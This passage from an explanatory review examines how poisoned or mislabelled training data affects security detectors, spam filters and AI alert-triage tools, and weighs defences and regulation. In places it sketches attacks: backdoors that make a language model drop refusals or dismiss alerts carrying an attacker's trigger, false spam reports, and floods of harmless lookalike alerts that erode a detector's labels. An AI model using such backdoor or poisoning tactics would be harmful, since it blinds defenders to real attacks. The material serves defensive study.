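The benchmark was also easier than it looks, because two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than AIDA, with no false positives. Broken links and faulty software also cause such errors in a working network, so the rates in the table may not apply elsewhere. In a second recorded scenario, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones.

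The false-positive rate also varied with the language model. The main experiments used GPT-4.1, from April 2025. When the researchers ran AIDA with five other models on 300 of the alerts, the false-positive rate implied by their scores ranged from 0.4% with Qwen3.5 9B to about 17% with Llama 3.1 8B. A company that replaced the model in its triage tool could see a large change in false alarms, and would have to rule out the new model as the cause before blaming poisoned data.

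When their searches found no records, the five common approaches dismissed most attack alerts. For harmless alerts, the search results changed the dismissal rate by no more than 2.8 percentage points. Gaps in the logs would therefore mostly cause missed attacks rather than false alarms. An intruder might be able to exploit this by deleting log entries, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test deliberate tampering.

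### What researchers have tested in security tools

None of these experiments poisoned a security tool protecting a real organisation. Apurba and colleagues came closest by poisoning a complete detector, but it was a research prototype run on a public dataset. Tsegai and colleagues tested realistic triage systems without poisoning them. The other studies tested image models, general language models and medical answers.

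Applying the main findings about poisoned pretraining and fine-tuning to security therefore requires extrapolation. A backdoored triage model might dismiss any alert that contains a certain file name, and an attacker could easily supply that trigger because he chooses his own file names. Souly and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can teach a model to drop its refusals after a trigger, which makes this plausible, but they did not train a model to dismiss alerts. Even the gibberish backdoor could matter. If a triage tool received an unreadable answer about an alert, it might close the alert and miss the attack, or send it to analysts and add to their workload, depending on how its developers had programmed it to handle errors.

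False alarms from poisoned pretraining are just as speculative. Someone could publish articles that describe a competitor's remote-support program as spyware, hoping that a triage model trained on them would treat alerts about the program as attacks. Alber and colleagues showed that false articles can change a model's answers. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples made a model treat chosen phrases as negative. Neither experiment measured decisions about alerts. A triage model also receives evidence from the alert itself, which might outweigh what it learned from the articles. But if several vendors built their tools on the same pretrained model, a successful attack could affect all of them, much as one false antivirus verdict spread to other products.

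## How a detector's own mistakes return as training data

A security tool's errors can also carry over into its next version. The detector turns some events into alerts, analysts or users judge some of those alerts, and their verdicts become training labels. Attacks that the detector misses never get a verdict, and tired analysts may dismiss real attacks as false alarms. Both errors tend to make the next version miss more attacks. False alarms can also multiply when a detector labels its own training data and nobody checks the labels.

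### One round of verdicts

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alerts in a month, 10 of them about real attacks. Analysts confirm 8 of the attacks and close the other 2 as false alarms, along with the 990 harmless alerts. Only 2 of the resulting 992 "benign" labels (0.2%) are wrong, but they cover a fifth of the attacks.

The effect on the next version depends on which attacks the analysts dismissed. In the table, the alerts fall into three groups, and the detector's features do not separate the alerts within a group any further. The new version learns from the verdicts and flags a group if more than half of its labels are "malicious":

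| Group | Alerts | Real attacks | Labelled "malicious" | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security software switched off | 5 | 4 | 4 (80%) | Flags it |
| Remote logins at night | 10 | 6 | 4 (40%) | Ignores it |
| Everything else | 985 | 0 | 0 | Ignores it |

If the next month brings the same events, the new version raises five alerts, four of them for real attacks. Its precision is 80%, up from 1%, but it now misses six of the ten attacks. If the two wrong verdicts had been correct, the new version would have flagged the first two groups and caught all ten attacks, with five false alarms and a precision of 67%.

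The share of attacks that analysts dismiss is assumed in this example. Ndichu and colleagues define an alert's true label separately from the analyst's label, so a SOC that later learns the true labels could measure the difference.

Verdicts also lose value as training labels when overloaded analysts rely on the detector's own score. If an analyst closes an alert because the detector gave it a low score, the label only repeats the old version's score and gives the new version no independent information, even though a person entered it.

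Correct verdicts can also arrive late. Yang and colleagues found that the SOC at the supercomputing centre detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but that investigations took 53 days on average. An owner who retrained the detector every month would often use verdicts from investigations that were still open, and would have to correct those labels later.

### Attacks that never raise an alert

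Analysts mostly see what the detector flags. Suppose five more attacks in the same month raised no alert, among a million other events. An analyst who checked 1,000 of the unflagged events at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any of the five. Other sources, such as user reports, can reveal some of the missed attacks. But the measures of alert fatigue that Ndichu and colleagues propose cover only alerts, so a SOC could do well on all of them while its detector missed most attacks.

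The owner has to decide whether and how to train the new version on unflagged events. If he leaves them out, the new version learns only from events the old version flagged, which are a poor sample of ordinary activity. If he labels them all "benign", nearly every label is right, but the wrong ones are on the attacks the old version missed.

The second choice makes earlier mistakes harder to undo. In the example, the new version raises no alerts for remote logins at night, so the following month's ten logins, six of them attacks, enter the training set as "benign". The share of such logins labelled "malicious" falls from 40% to 20% (4 of 20), and to 13% a month later. Before the ten new logins were added, correcting the analysts' two wrong verdicts would have raised the share to 60% and restored the alerts. Once they are added, the same correction would raise it only to 30%.

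A false alarm is more likely to be corrected than a missed attack, because the detector shows it to an analyst. The 985 harmless alerts in the last row of the table disappeared for this reason. Feedback from analysts therefore tends to remove false alarms and preserve missed attacks. But false alarms can persist if silence counts as agreement. For example, a spam filter might treat every message left in the spam folder as confirmed spam. A user who never opens the folder would then confirm all of the filter's false positives, and the next version would block similar mail with more confidence.

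### Detectors that label their own data

Some researchers have tried to update detectors without analysts' verdicts. In self-training, a detector's predictions on new files serve as labels for its next update. Usually the detector keeps only its most confident predictions. *DroidEvolver* (2019) presented an Android malware detector that could update itself continually without true labels or human involvement.

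In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) retested DroidEvolver after removing sources of bias from the original evaluation. According to *ADAPT*, one of these was an unrealistic ratio of harmless apps to malware. They found flaws in how DroidEvolver produced and used its labels, and its performance soon began to fall as the model poisoned itself.

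Suppose a detector has ten training examples of remote-support programs, nine malicious and one harmless, and so gives every such program a malicious score of 90%. Forty new ones arrive, all harmless. True labels would lower the score to 9 in 50, or 18%. If the detector labels the files itself, it marks all 40 as malicious, and the score rises to 98%. The reverse happens with malware that looks harmless. If one training example in ten of some kind of file is malicious, the detector scores that kind at 10% and labels 40 new malicious files as harmless. The score then falls to 2%, although true labels would raise it to 82%. Keeping only confident predictions does not prevent either error, because the detector is confident in its wrong labels.

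Kan and colleagues proposed a sturdier version, DroidEvolver++. *ADAPT* later compared it with other self-training methods on five collections of files in date order, updating the detectors as new files arrived. The table shows three of the collections, with the average error rates over each test period:

| Detector | Android, false positives | Android, missed | Windows, false positives | Windows, missed | PDF, false positives | PDF, missed |
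|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, never updated | 0.66% | 65.6% | 3.58% | 11.4% | 0.14% | 3.2% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 9.88% | 45.8% | 91.8% | 1.8% | 0.01% | 80.0% |
| DroidEvolver++ | 7.84% | 47.1% | 24.9% | 22.8% | 19.3% | 0.3% |
| Insomnia | 0.70% | 60.6% | 6.06% | 18.5% | 0.09% | 15.4% |
| MORSE | 4.50% | 54.7% | 6.34% | 13.7% | 0.12% | 4.2% |
| XGBoost with ADAPT | 0.24% | 56.6% | 4.45% | 8.7% | 0.10% | 2.0% |
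| XGBoost, retrained on true labels | 0.52% | 41.2% | 3.46% | 10.1% | 0.09% | 1.0% |

Self-training can make a detector flag too many harmless files or miss too much malware. Adaptive Random Forest flagged 92% of harmless Windows files, but on PDF documents it flagged almost no harmless files and missed 80% of the malicious ones. This is probably because once a detector puts too many files in one class, each update makes it more likely to choose that class again. DroidEvolver++ flagged between 8% and 25% of harmless files on four of the five collections. On the fifth, a second set of Android apps, it flagged only 0.33% of harmless apps but missed 66% of the malware.

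The Windows figures may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose the Windows test settings using a different Windows dataset. But they tuned the PDF detectors on earlier PDFs, so the same explanation does not apply to the PDF failures. The first row is also an imperfect baseline, since DroidEvolver++ and Adaptive Random Forest are different kinds of model from XGBoost and might have made more errors even without self-training.

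The two methods with the most extreme results are also the two that update without reusing their original training data. Insomnia, MORSE and ADAPT train on the original, correctly labelled files along with files they label themselves. The correct labels counteract some of the new errors, which may be why these methods never failed as badly. MORSE still flagged almost seven times as many harmless Android apps as the detector that was never updated.

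Self-training works best when files change slowly. If the detector still labels most of this month's files correctly, training on those labels moves its decision boundary far enough to handle next month's files. *ADAPT* illustrates this with two groups of points that slowly rotate around each other. By the third step, the original boundary puts most points on the wrong side, but a boundary adjusted at each step using only its own predictions still separates the groups. After a sudden change, such as a new kind of malware, the first set of labels would already be wrong.

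New malware causes a second problem. Malware changes faster than harmless software, so a detector's confidence in its "malicious" verdicts falls over time. Under a fixed confidence requirement of, say, 90%, it would accept fewer and fewer new examples of malware and fill its training set with harmless files. ADAPT therefore keeps adjusting its requirement $\tau$ for each class, moving it towards the detector's average confidence $\mu$ in that class:

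$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tau$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how fast the requirement moves. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and average confidence in "malicious" verdicts has dropped to 80%, the requirement falls from 90% to 85%. The detector then learns from more new malware but also accepts more wrong labels.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data. If 1 app in 1,000 were malicious, ADAPT would raise XGBoost's precision from 5% to 15% on the Android apps in the table, because both error rates fell. On the other set of Android apps, it cut missed malware from 43% to 22%, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%, so precision would fall from 5.6% to 3.3%. On both sets, the best detector retrained on true labels still scored more than 10 points higher in F1 than the best version of ADAPT.

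In *LFreeDA*, Li and Bertino (2025) report a better result for Windows malware. Their system trains on labelled and unlabelled files together and discards the self-made labels that look unreliable. They say it performs as well as leading methods that receive true labels for 300 of the new files. If other researchers confirm this, self-training could save analysts from examining a few hundred files per update, which would be useful but far from enough to replace them. In *MORPH* (2024), analysts label selected files and the detector labels others, though *ADAPT* criticises MORPH for its many false positives.

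### Model collapse

A related problem arises when developers train generative models, which produce text or images, on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that this causes "model collapse". According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events in the original data disappear and the model's behaviour becomes much narrower.

Sampling alone can remove a rare expression from the training data. If an expression appears in 1% of texts and a model produces 100 texts for its successor to learn from, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. The successor then has no way to learn the expression, and neither does any later model that trains only on generated text.

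Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most such studies made each new dataset replace the old one, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original. If only the latest generated stories served as training data, the error on test stories rose with every round. If the researchers kept the original and all the generated stories, the error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so even these did not come from people.)

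A model that generates the shapes of molecules gave similar results. With pictures of faces, keeping the old data slowed the decline, but the error still rose gradually and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

For a simple linear model, the difference follows from a sum. Take the error from fitting the first dataset as one unit. If each round replaces the data, it adds another unit, so the error after ten rounds is 10. If the data accumulates, round $i$ adds at most about $1/i^2$ units, and

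$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots < 1.65$$

however many rounds follow. The extra data alone does not explain this. If the training set grows just as fast but contains only generated data from the latest model, round $i$ adds $1/i$. This sum reaches 2.9 after ten rounds and has no upper limit.

By 2026, researchers disagreed partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided when the error stays below a fixed limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares the error with that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. In the linear example, ten natural datasets would reduce the error to roughly 0.1 units, compared with up to 1.55 for one natural and nine generated datasets. The mixed data's error therefore counts as severe collapse under the second definition but not as collapse under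 the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites Kazdan and colleagues' finding that accumulating generated data gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

The other open question is how much generated data can be used in training without harming the model. *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes their work as showing that collapse persists even when developers mix in real data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, consider collapse inevitable if all the data is generated, but cite a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that stability also depends on the quality of the first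 model and the way the training set grows. Researchers largely agree that replacing all the real data is harmful, but they don't agree on what share of generated data is safe.

Most of this applies only indirectly to security detectors. Xie and Hu associate model collapse mainly with generative models. A malware detector generates labels, not files, so the files in its training set remain real and rare ones do not vanish. Its errors are closer to those of self-training. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* examines a case between self-training and model collapse, namely whether labels from earlier models can lead a later one to discard useful features before training. Model collapse itself could affect a language model that writes practice alerts or incident reports to train its successor, and unusual attacks would probably disappear from them first.

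### Exclusions in hand-written rules

Although written rules do not learn, people change them in response to false alarms, and those changes can accumulate too. When a rule fires on harmless activity, its maintainers can add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not fire. *The Exclusion Ratchet* measured what happens to exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many commercial and open-source tools use.

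Over nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended narrower than they began. When maintainers added an exclusion, the rule was a median of 492 days old.

One rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies of files. Backup software routinely loads it, and so does ransomware just before encrypting a disk. The rule gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 are still in force and the other three only changed their spelling. In October 2022, the maintainers excluded everything in the two standard folders for installed programs and, in a comment, asked users to replace this exclusion with the exact programs they use. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

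*The Exclusion Ratchet* suggests that people review a rule when it fires, so an exclusion removes the alerts that would have prompted someone to reconsider the exclusion. The detector that ignored remote logins at night had the same problem. The study did not test this explanation, but the timing fits it, since 76% of the withdrawals whose timing it could measure came within a year. A rule's importance seemed to make no difference, since maintainers were no quicker to withdraw an exclusion from the only rule for an attack technique than from one of several.

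The study examined the text of hand-written rules, not learned models. It did not examine any company's alerts, observe any attacker or measure which attacks the rules missed. Many of the exclusions may be right for the organisations that use them. The count is also approximate. A program identified 1,642 exclusions, and a researcher who checked a sample by hand confirmed 48 of the 58 cases that could be decided. At that rate, about 1,360 would be genuine.

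### How an attacker can enter the loop

False user reports are the most direct way to corrupt a filter's training data. The spammers who reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" wanted the filter to miss spam, but the same method could make it block legitimate mail. Suppose 30 readers of a newsletter report it as spam and 20 others move it out of the spam folder. A rival who subscribes with 1,000 accounts and reports every issue raises the share of "spam" reports from 60% to 98%. A filter that trusted all reports equally would learn to block the newsletter. Google described only attempts with "not spam" reports and did not say whether any worked.

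An attacker can also use a detector's false alarms to poison its training data. He sets off many alerts with harmless activity that resembles his planned attack closely enough to trigger the same alerts. If 6 of 10 earlier alerts of that kind were real, the detector has learned to score them at 60%. After 90 harmless imitations, which analysts correctly close as false alarms, only 6 of 100 are labeled "malicious", and the next version no longer flags this kind of activity. Tired analysts would make this easier, but the attack works even if they make no mistakes. If the SOC responded to the flood by excluding these alerts, the attacker would get the same result without waiting for a new model.

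The attacker would need a way to cause such alerts that looks innocent when investigated, perhaps through a hijacked employee account. Automatic blocking would stop many floods from outside. But authorised checks at the supercomputing centre set off millions of harmless alerts, so a large number of them is not suspicious in itself.

The evidence for this kind of attack is indirect. Neither the SpamBayes experiments nor the experiments on gradually poisoning network traffic involved analysts' verdicts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* shows that exclusions tend to last, and that 64.1% of those based on a file's name or location would apply to any ordinary program given the right name. An attacker can look up these exclusions in the public rules without flooding anyone. The study also cites an experiment by Uetz and colleagues, who evaded nearly half of a set of widely used detection rules in a working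 company network, though not by manipulating verdicts.

Attackers can also exploit the way files are chosen for analysts to label. Some owners run a second program, a drift detector, which picks out files unlike those in the training set for analysts to examine. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, study attacks on these programs, which differ from malware classifiers in purpose and design. An attacker who made new malware look familiar to the drift detector could keep it from reaching the analysts, so it would never get a true label.

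## Finding and removing bad data

The owner of a detector can check its training data before each update and remove examples that look wrong. Most methods use statistics to find them. Each method assumes that bad examples differ from good ones in a particular way, and it misses poisoned examples that don't. Every method also discards some good data. If the discarded data includes unusual but harmless software, cleaning the training set can cause false positives.

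### Removing outliers

A common approach, which needs only the training examples and their labels, is to discard examples that look unlike the rest of their class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five versions in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The simplest averages the features of each class and discards the examples farthest from their class's average. Three others measure, respectively, distance only along the line between the two averages, distance to an example's nearest neighbours, and how badly an example fits the main patterns in the data. The fifth trains a model on all the data and discards the examples the model fits worst.

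The reasoning for filtering out outliers is that an attacker with few examples needs extreme ones, because poison that resembles clean data hardly changes the model. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used extreme examples, with at least 90,000 words in each message. But poison with a narrow target can look ordinary, such as spam that mentions a rival bidder's name. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) adds that attackers can defeat these filters by placing poisoned examples close to one another.

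### Testing the effect of each example

Nelson and colleagues proposed a method called "reject on negative impact", or RONI, which measures how much a training example harms a filter. The filter's owner draws a small training set and a validation set from a pool of reliably labeled messages, trains the filter with and without the new message, and counts the validation messages that the filter gets wrong each time. The owner repeats this with other random samples and rejects the message if it causes many extra errors on average.

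For example, suppose a training sample contains 10 spam and 10 legitimate messages. "Lunch" appears in nine of the legitimate messages, "meeting" in five, and neither appears in the spam. The validation set has 10 legitimate messages. In six of them "lunch" is the only word the filter knows, and in the other four it is "meeting". In SpamBayes, a message with one known word gets that word's score, and a score of 0.15 or below means "legitimate". With the same settings as in the earlier SpamBayes example, the results are:

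| Spam message added | Score of "lunch" | Score of "meeting" | Legitimate messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 |
| One with every common word | 0.13 | 0.20 | 4 |
| One with only "tender" and a bidder's name | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 |

An owner could keep out the dictionary message by rejecting any message that makes the filter misclassify more than two additional legitimate ones. The focused attack passes this test because nothing in the validation set resembles the bid it is meant to block. The test also depends on the sample being small, because with 10,000 messages of each kind and the same proportions, one extra spam message would leave both scores close to 0.

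Nelson and colleagues tested RONI with 20 training messages, 50 validation messages and five random samples. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between the two figures separated the two groups perfectly, but 120 messages are too few to show that RONI rarely rejects ordinary spam by mistake. A test that wrongly rejected 2% of ordinary spam would have about a 9% chance of rejecting none of the 120. RONI could not distinguish focused-attack messages from ordinary spam.

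RONI did no better against poisoned Android apps. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) introduced StingRay, an attack that adds a few features of the attacker's malware to each of many harmless apps. No single app does much harm, but together they can make the detector miss the malware. RONI finished running on 97 attacks that had succeeded against the Drebin detector, and it stopped none of them. A version that measures the effect on the attacker's own malware stopped 15%, but a real defender would rarely know which malware to test. Both methods were also too slow for the study's image classifier, because they would have required training more than 50,000 networks for each level of harm tested.

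### Finding labels that the other data contradicts

The owner of a training set can find likely label errors by comparing each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples. The owner divides the set into, say, ten parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other nine, so that no example influences its own prediction. If a file is labeled "malicious" but the model gives it a 2% chance of being malicious, the label is a good candidate for review.

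Comparing labels with a model's predictions works well for finding scattered mistakes. Suppose a packaging tool produced 1,000 harmless files in the training set, and 20 of them are labeled "malicious" by accident. The model learns that about 2% of such files are malicious, so its predictions differ from exactly those 20 labels.

Suppose the faulty antivirus signature from the earlier case wrongly labelled 600 of the 1,000 files "malicious". The same errors occur in all ten parts, so the model gives every file a score of about 60%, which makes the 600 wrong labels look right and the 400 correct ones look wrong. An owner who automatically replaced every label to which the model gave a probability below 50% would make all 1,000 labels wrong and ensure that the detector flags these files. The same can happen when an attacker submits several mislabelled copies of one program, because each copy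 makes the labels on the others look correct.

A correct label on an unusual file can also look like a mistake. A harmless program that behaves like malware will get a high malware score from a model that has seen few others like it. Relabeling it "malicious" creates a false positive, so a person should check suspect labels before anyone changes them.

### Looking for backdoors inside a model

A neural network turns each file into several successive lists of numbers before classifying it. These internal representations can differ between poisoned and ordinary examples with the same label. For example, the network may classify an ordinary program as benign because of many small signs, but a poisoned one mainly because of the trigger. One method groups the examples in a class by their representations and looks for a suspicious group. Another, called "spectral signatures", finds the direction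 in which the representations vary most and removes the examples farthest along it. Both methods need the training set and a model already trained on it.

Severi and Meyer adapted these ideas to Windows malware detectors, including one that was not a neural network. In place of internal numbers they used the 32 features that mattered most to the detector. They also tried an isolation forest, which splits the data at random again and again and treats files that soon end up alone as outliers. The training set had about 300,000 harmless files and 6,000 poisoned ones. For LightGBM, the results depended on how the attacker had chosen the trigger:

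| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed | Malware with trigger detected after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare feature values | Clustering | 64% | 34% | 74% |
| | Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 71% |
| | Isolation forest | 100% | 3.7% | 99% |
| Values that occur together in harmless files | Clustering | 27% | 38% | 84% |
| | Spectral signatures | 5% | 15% | 79% |
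| | Isolation forest | 3.4% | 3.0% | 84% |

Without a filter, the detector caught 59% of malware with the rare trigger and 83% of malware with the trigger that imitated harmless files. The isolation forest completely stopped the attack that used the rare trigger. Against the other trigger, it removed poisoned files at only a slightly higher rate than harmless ones. Its success also depended on the 32 features. When run on all the features, it found only about 1% of the poisoned files.

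The attacker can therefore choose between a strong trigger and an inconspicuous one. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies this trade-off, including attacks that poison harmless programs chosen because they resemble malware.

An owner can also repair the model without finding the poisoned files. Spelter and colleagues disabled parts of the network and retrained it, which cut the backdoor's success rate to between 1% and 3% in most cases, but only to 26% in one.

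### Attacks built to pass the filters

In 2018, Koh and colleagues showed that attackers could plan for outlier removal. All the existing attacks they tried failed against their five filters because those attacks weren't designed to evade filters. Their own attacks placed the poisoned examples in a few tight clusters, so each had close neighbours and looked normal. They also calculated how far an example could be from its class's average without being discarded, and searched for the most damaging examples within that limit.

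Each filter removed 5% of each class, but adding 3% poison still raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam collection and from 12% to 29% on a collection of film reviews. One of the attacks had little effect on handwritten digits, so the danger varies with the data. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which few real attackers would. Koh and colleagues got past outlier removal, but an owner who tested the spam filter on trusted messages before release would have noticed the 24% error rate. Attacks on a few chosen files are harder to notice. Bi-Iocane, for instance, still succeeded 82% of the time against the strongest of six defences.

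Many newer defences look at how a model learns. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), poisoned examples often have a low loss early in training, meaning that the model quickly learns to reproduce their labels, because a trigger is an easy pattern to learn. These defences therefore flag the examples that the model fits best, whereas one of the 2018 filters discarded those the model fitted worst.

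*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) builds a model that learns the backdoor especially well. The method keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains a larger share of poisoned examples, and makes the model unlearn the other half. More of the poisoned examples then have a low loss, so the next selection contains an even larger share of them. The final model helps identify the poisoned examples, and the owner trains a new model on the remaining data. However, some clean examples have an equally low loss. In malware data, these might include thousands of nearly identical harmless installers.

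In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), researchers took a dataset of pictures and captions from the web, discarded the 10% of pairs that looked most unusual, and retrained the model. This removed most of the backdoor threat and hardly changed accuracy on clean images. When the trigger was a small patch, discarding 1% was enough. The researchers also found much noise in the dataset, which may explain why losing a tenth of it did so little harm. Discarding this much data is riskier for a malware detector, because average accuracy can hide a false positive on one important program.

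### How filtering can cause false positives

Suppose a training set has 100,000 harmless files, of which 300 are programs that control factory machines. These programs communicate with hardware in ways that few other harmless programs do. A filter that discards the most unusual 5% of the harmless files removes 5,000 files, and all 300 programs may be among them. If they are, a detector trained on the remaining files is likely to flag factory-control software, as the detector in the earlier example flagged remote-support programs. A test set cleaned with the same filter would not reveal the problem.

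*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) notes that outlier detection can select harmless outliers. In Severi and Meyer's results, the isolation forest's best run for LightGBM removed all 6,000 poisoned files but also 11,184 harmless ones, so 65% of what it discarded was good data. This happens because clean files far outnumber poisoned ones, the same base-rate problem that affects alerts.

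Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested a filter for a company that keeps adding new files to its training set. Three models examine each file's byte values, its text and libraries, and its structure, and the company accepts the file only if all three agree. The filter removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered poisoned files but kept only 84.5% of the clean ones. If 100 of 10,000 incoming files were poisoned, it would reject about 96 of them and 1,535 clean files. The rejected clean files are probably the ambiguous ones, because models tend to disagree about those.

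The poisoned files in this experiment were malware with the label "benign". The researchers did not test the retrained detector after filtering, but their other measurements suggest that removing such poison can itself raise the false-positive rate:

| Training data | Malware detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| Lightly altered malware labelled benign | 86.0% | 0.9% |
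| Heavily altered malware labelled benign | 93.1% | 2.0% |

A perfect filter would restore the detector in the first row, which catches more malware than the detector trained on lightly altered malware but raises more than three times as many false alarms. The poisoned detector still ranked malware above harmless files almost as well as before, so most of the difference comes from a stricter threshold. The owner could undo the increase in false alarms by raising the threshold again, as with simple label noise. Dolejš and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It used 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, and the attacker tailored his files to a stand-in model, not to the filter.

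A filter can also do more harm than the attack. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* tested a filter that trains many small models on separate portions of the data and lets them vote on each example. On the Drebin data, the filter rejected every training example. On data for predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit, it correctly identified the poisoned examples but also marked many genuine positives as suspicious, and F1 fell to about a third of its earlier value. Losing those positives should mostly cause the model to miss flaws that attackers will exploit.

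No published experiment seems to directly measure how many false positives filtering causes. Severi and Meyer counted discarded files, but their filtering results do not include a false-positive rate. A better test would run a filter on a training set with no poison, retrain the detector and count false alarms on rare harmless software. Until then, a detector's owner can at least examine the discarded harmless files in groups and put back any group that analysts recognise as legitimate.

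### Controls based on where data came from

Other controls use an example's history, so they work even when poisoned examples look ordinary. The most basic is a record of who supplied each file, when it arrived, where its label came from and which versions of the detector trained on it. A company that discovers a false positive can use these records to trace the training examples that caused it.

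*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends keeping these records in a signed database where users can add entries but not change old ones. Each version of a dataset gets a cryptographic hash, and anyone who revises the data signs the change. Before each training run, the owner checks the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stops the run and looks for unauthorised changes.

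Comparing a file's hash with one recorded on arrival would reveal whether an intruder had altered stored records, the kind of access Spelter and colleagues gave their attacker. It would miss a file that was poisoned before it arrived, because matching hashes show only that the file has not changed since then.

Limiting how much each source can contribute makes poisoning harder. In the earlier backdoor example, the attacker contributed 1,000 harmless programs. If the company accepted no more than 20 files from each uploader, he would need 50 accounts. Unless accounts are hard to create, that would do little to stop a group like the spammers who attacked Gmail's filter. The limit can also cause false positives. A large software maker might supply 5,000 harmless programs, and a company that kept only 20 would know little about the rest.

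Waiting before using antivirus labels gives vendors time to correct them. The StingRay researchers created 19,632 altered apps from apps labelled benign in the Drebin dataset. When they checked the original apps with VirusTotal, it now flagged the originals of 7,785 altered apps (40%) as malicious. The researchers thought vendors had probably learned to detect these apps after Drebin's creators labelled them. The 40% is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because the researchers had picked apps that resembled malware.

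A drawback of delay is that the detector learns about new malware later. If a company tried to avoid this by using "malicious" labels immediately and delaying only "benign" ones, its newest training files would all be malicious, and the detector could learn to recognise new programs instead of malware. TESSERACT's rule on matching dates prevents this mistake, and delaying both kinds of label equally avoids it here.

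Records of origin also let a company test a whole source. Suppose a detector trained on 20 sources flags a customer's harmless installer. The company trains 20 more versions, each without one source, and scans the installer with all of them. If only the version without source 7 doesn't flag the installer, the company can search source 7 for the bad data. This takes far fewer training runs than testing every file separately. The test fails if an attacker has spread enough poison over several sources that the detector still flags the installer when any one of them is removed. And if source 7 was the only one with harmless factory software, removing it permanently would fix this false positive but cause many others.

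### Official guidance and European law

The May 2025 guidance also comes from the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). It sets out ten general practices, including using reliable sources, digital signatures, encryption and access controls, and assessing risks regularly. It then covers three risks in more detail: data from outside suppliers, deliberately altered data and data drift.

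For outside data, the guidance recommends that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data. It advises organisations not to use web-crawled data yet if they lack the resources to check it. Where no trusted curator exists, it suggests relying on agreement between sources, such as accepting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. This works only if the sources are independent, unlike the copied antivirus verdicts.

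For altered data, it recommends removing anomalies and cleaning the data before every training run, removing near-copies, and combining several models. It also calls for representative training data, but removing anomalies can undermine this by discarding rare harmless examples. If there are few poisoned examples, it suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this approach for backdoors, because extra clean data gave little protection.

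The speed of a change in performance is also weak evidence of whether drift or poisoning caused it. According to the guidance, slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. But an attacker who uses the Boiling Frog method adds poison slowly so that its effects look like drift, and a company merger, which the guidance lists as a cause of drift, can change network activity overnight.

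The guidance is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act is binding. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also document how they collected the data and where it came from. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

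Most spam filters and malware detectors probably fall outside both articles. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A tool that monitors employees' behaviour for signs of insider attacks might still count as high-risk under the rules on AI at work. These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery.

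## Training and running a detector that tolerates bad data

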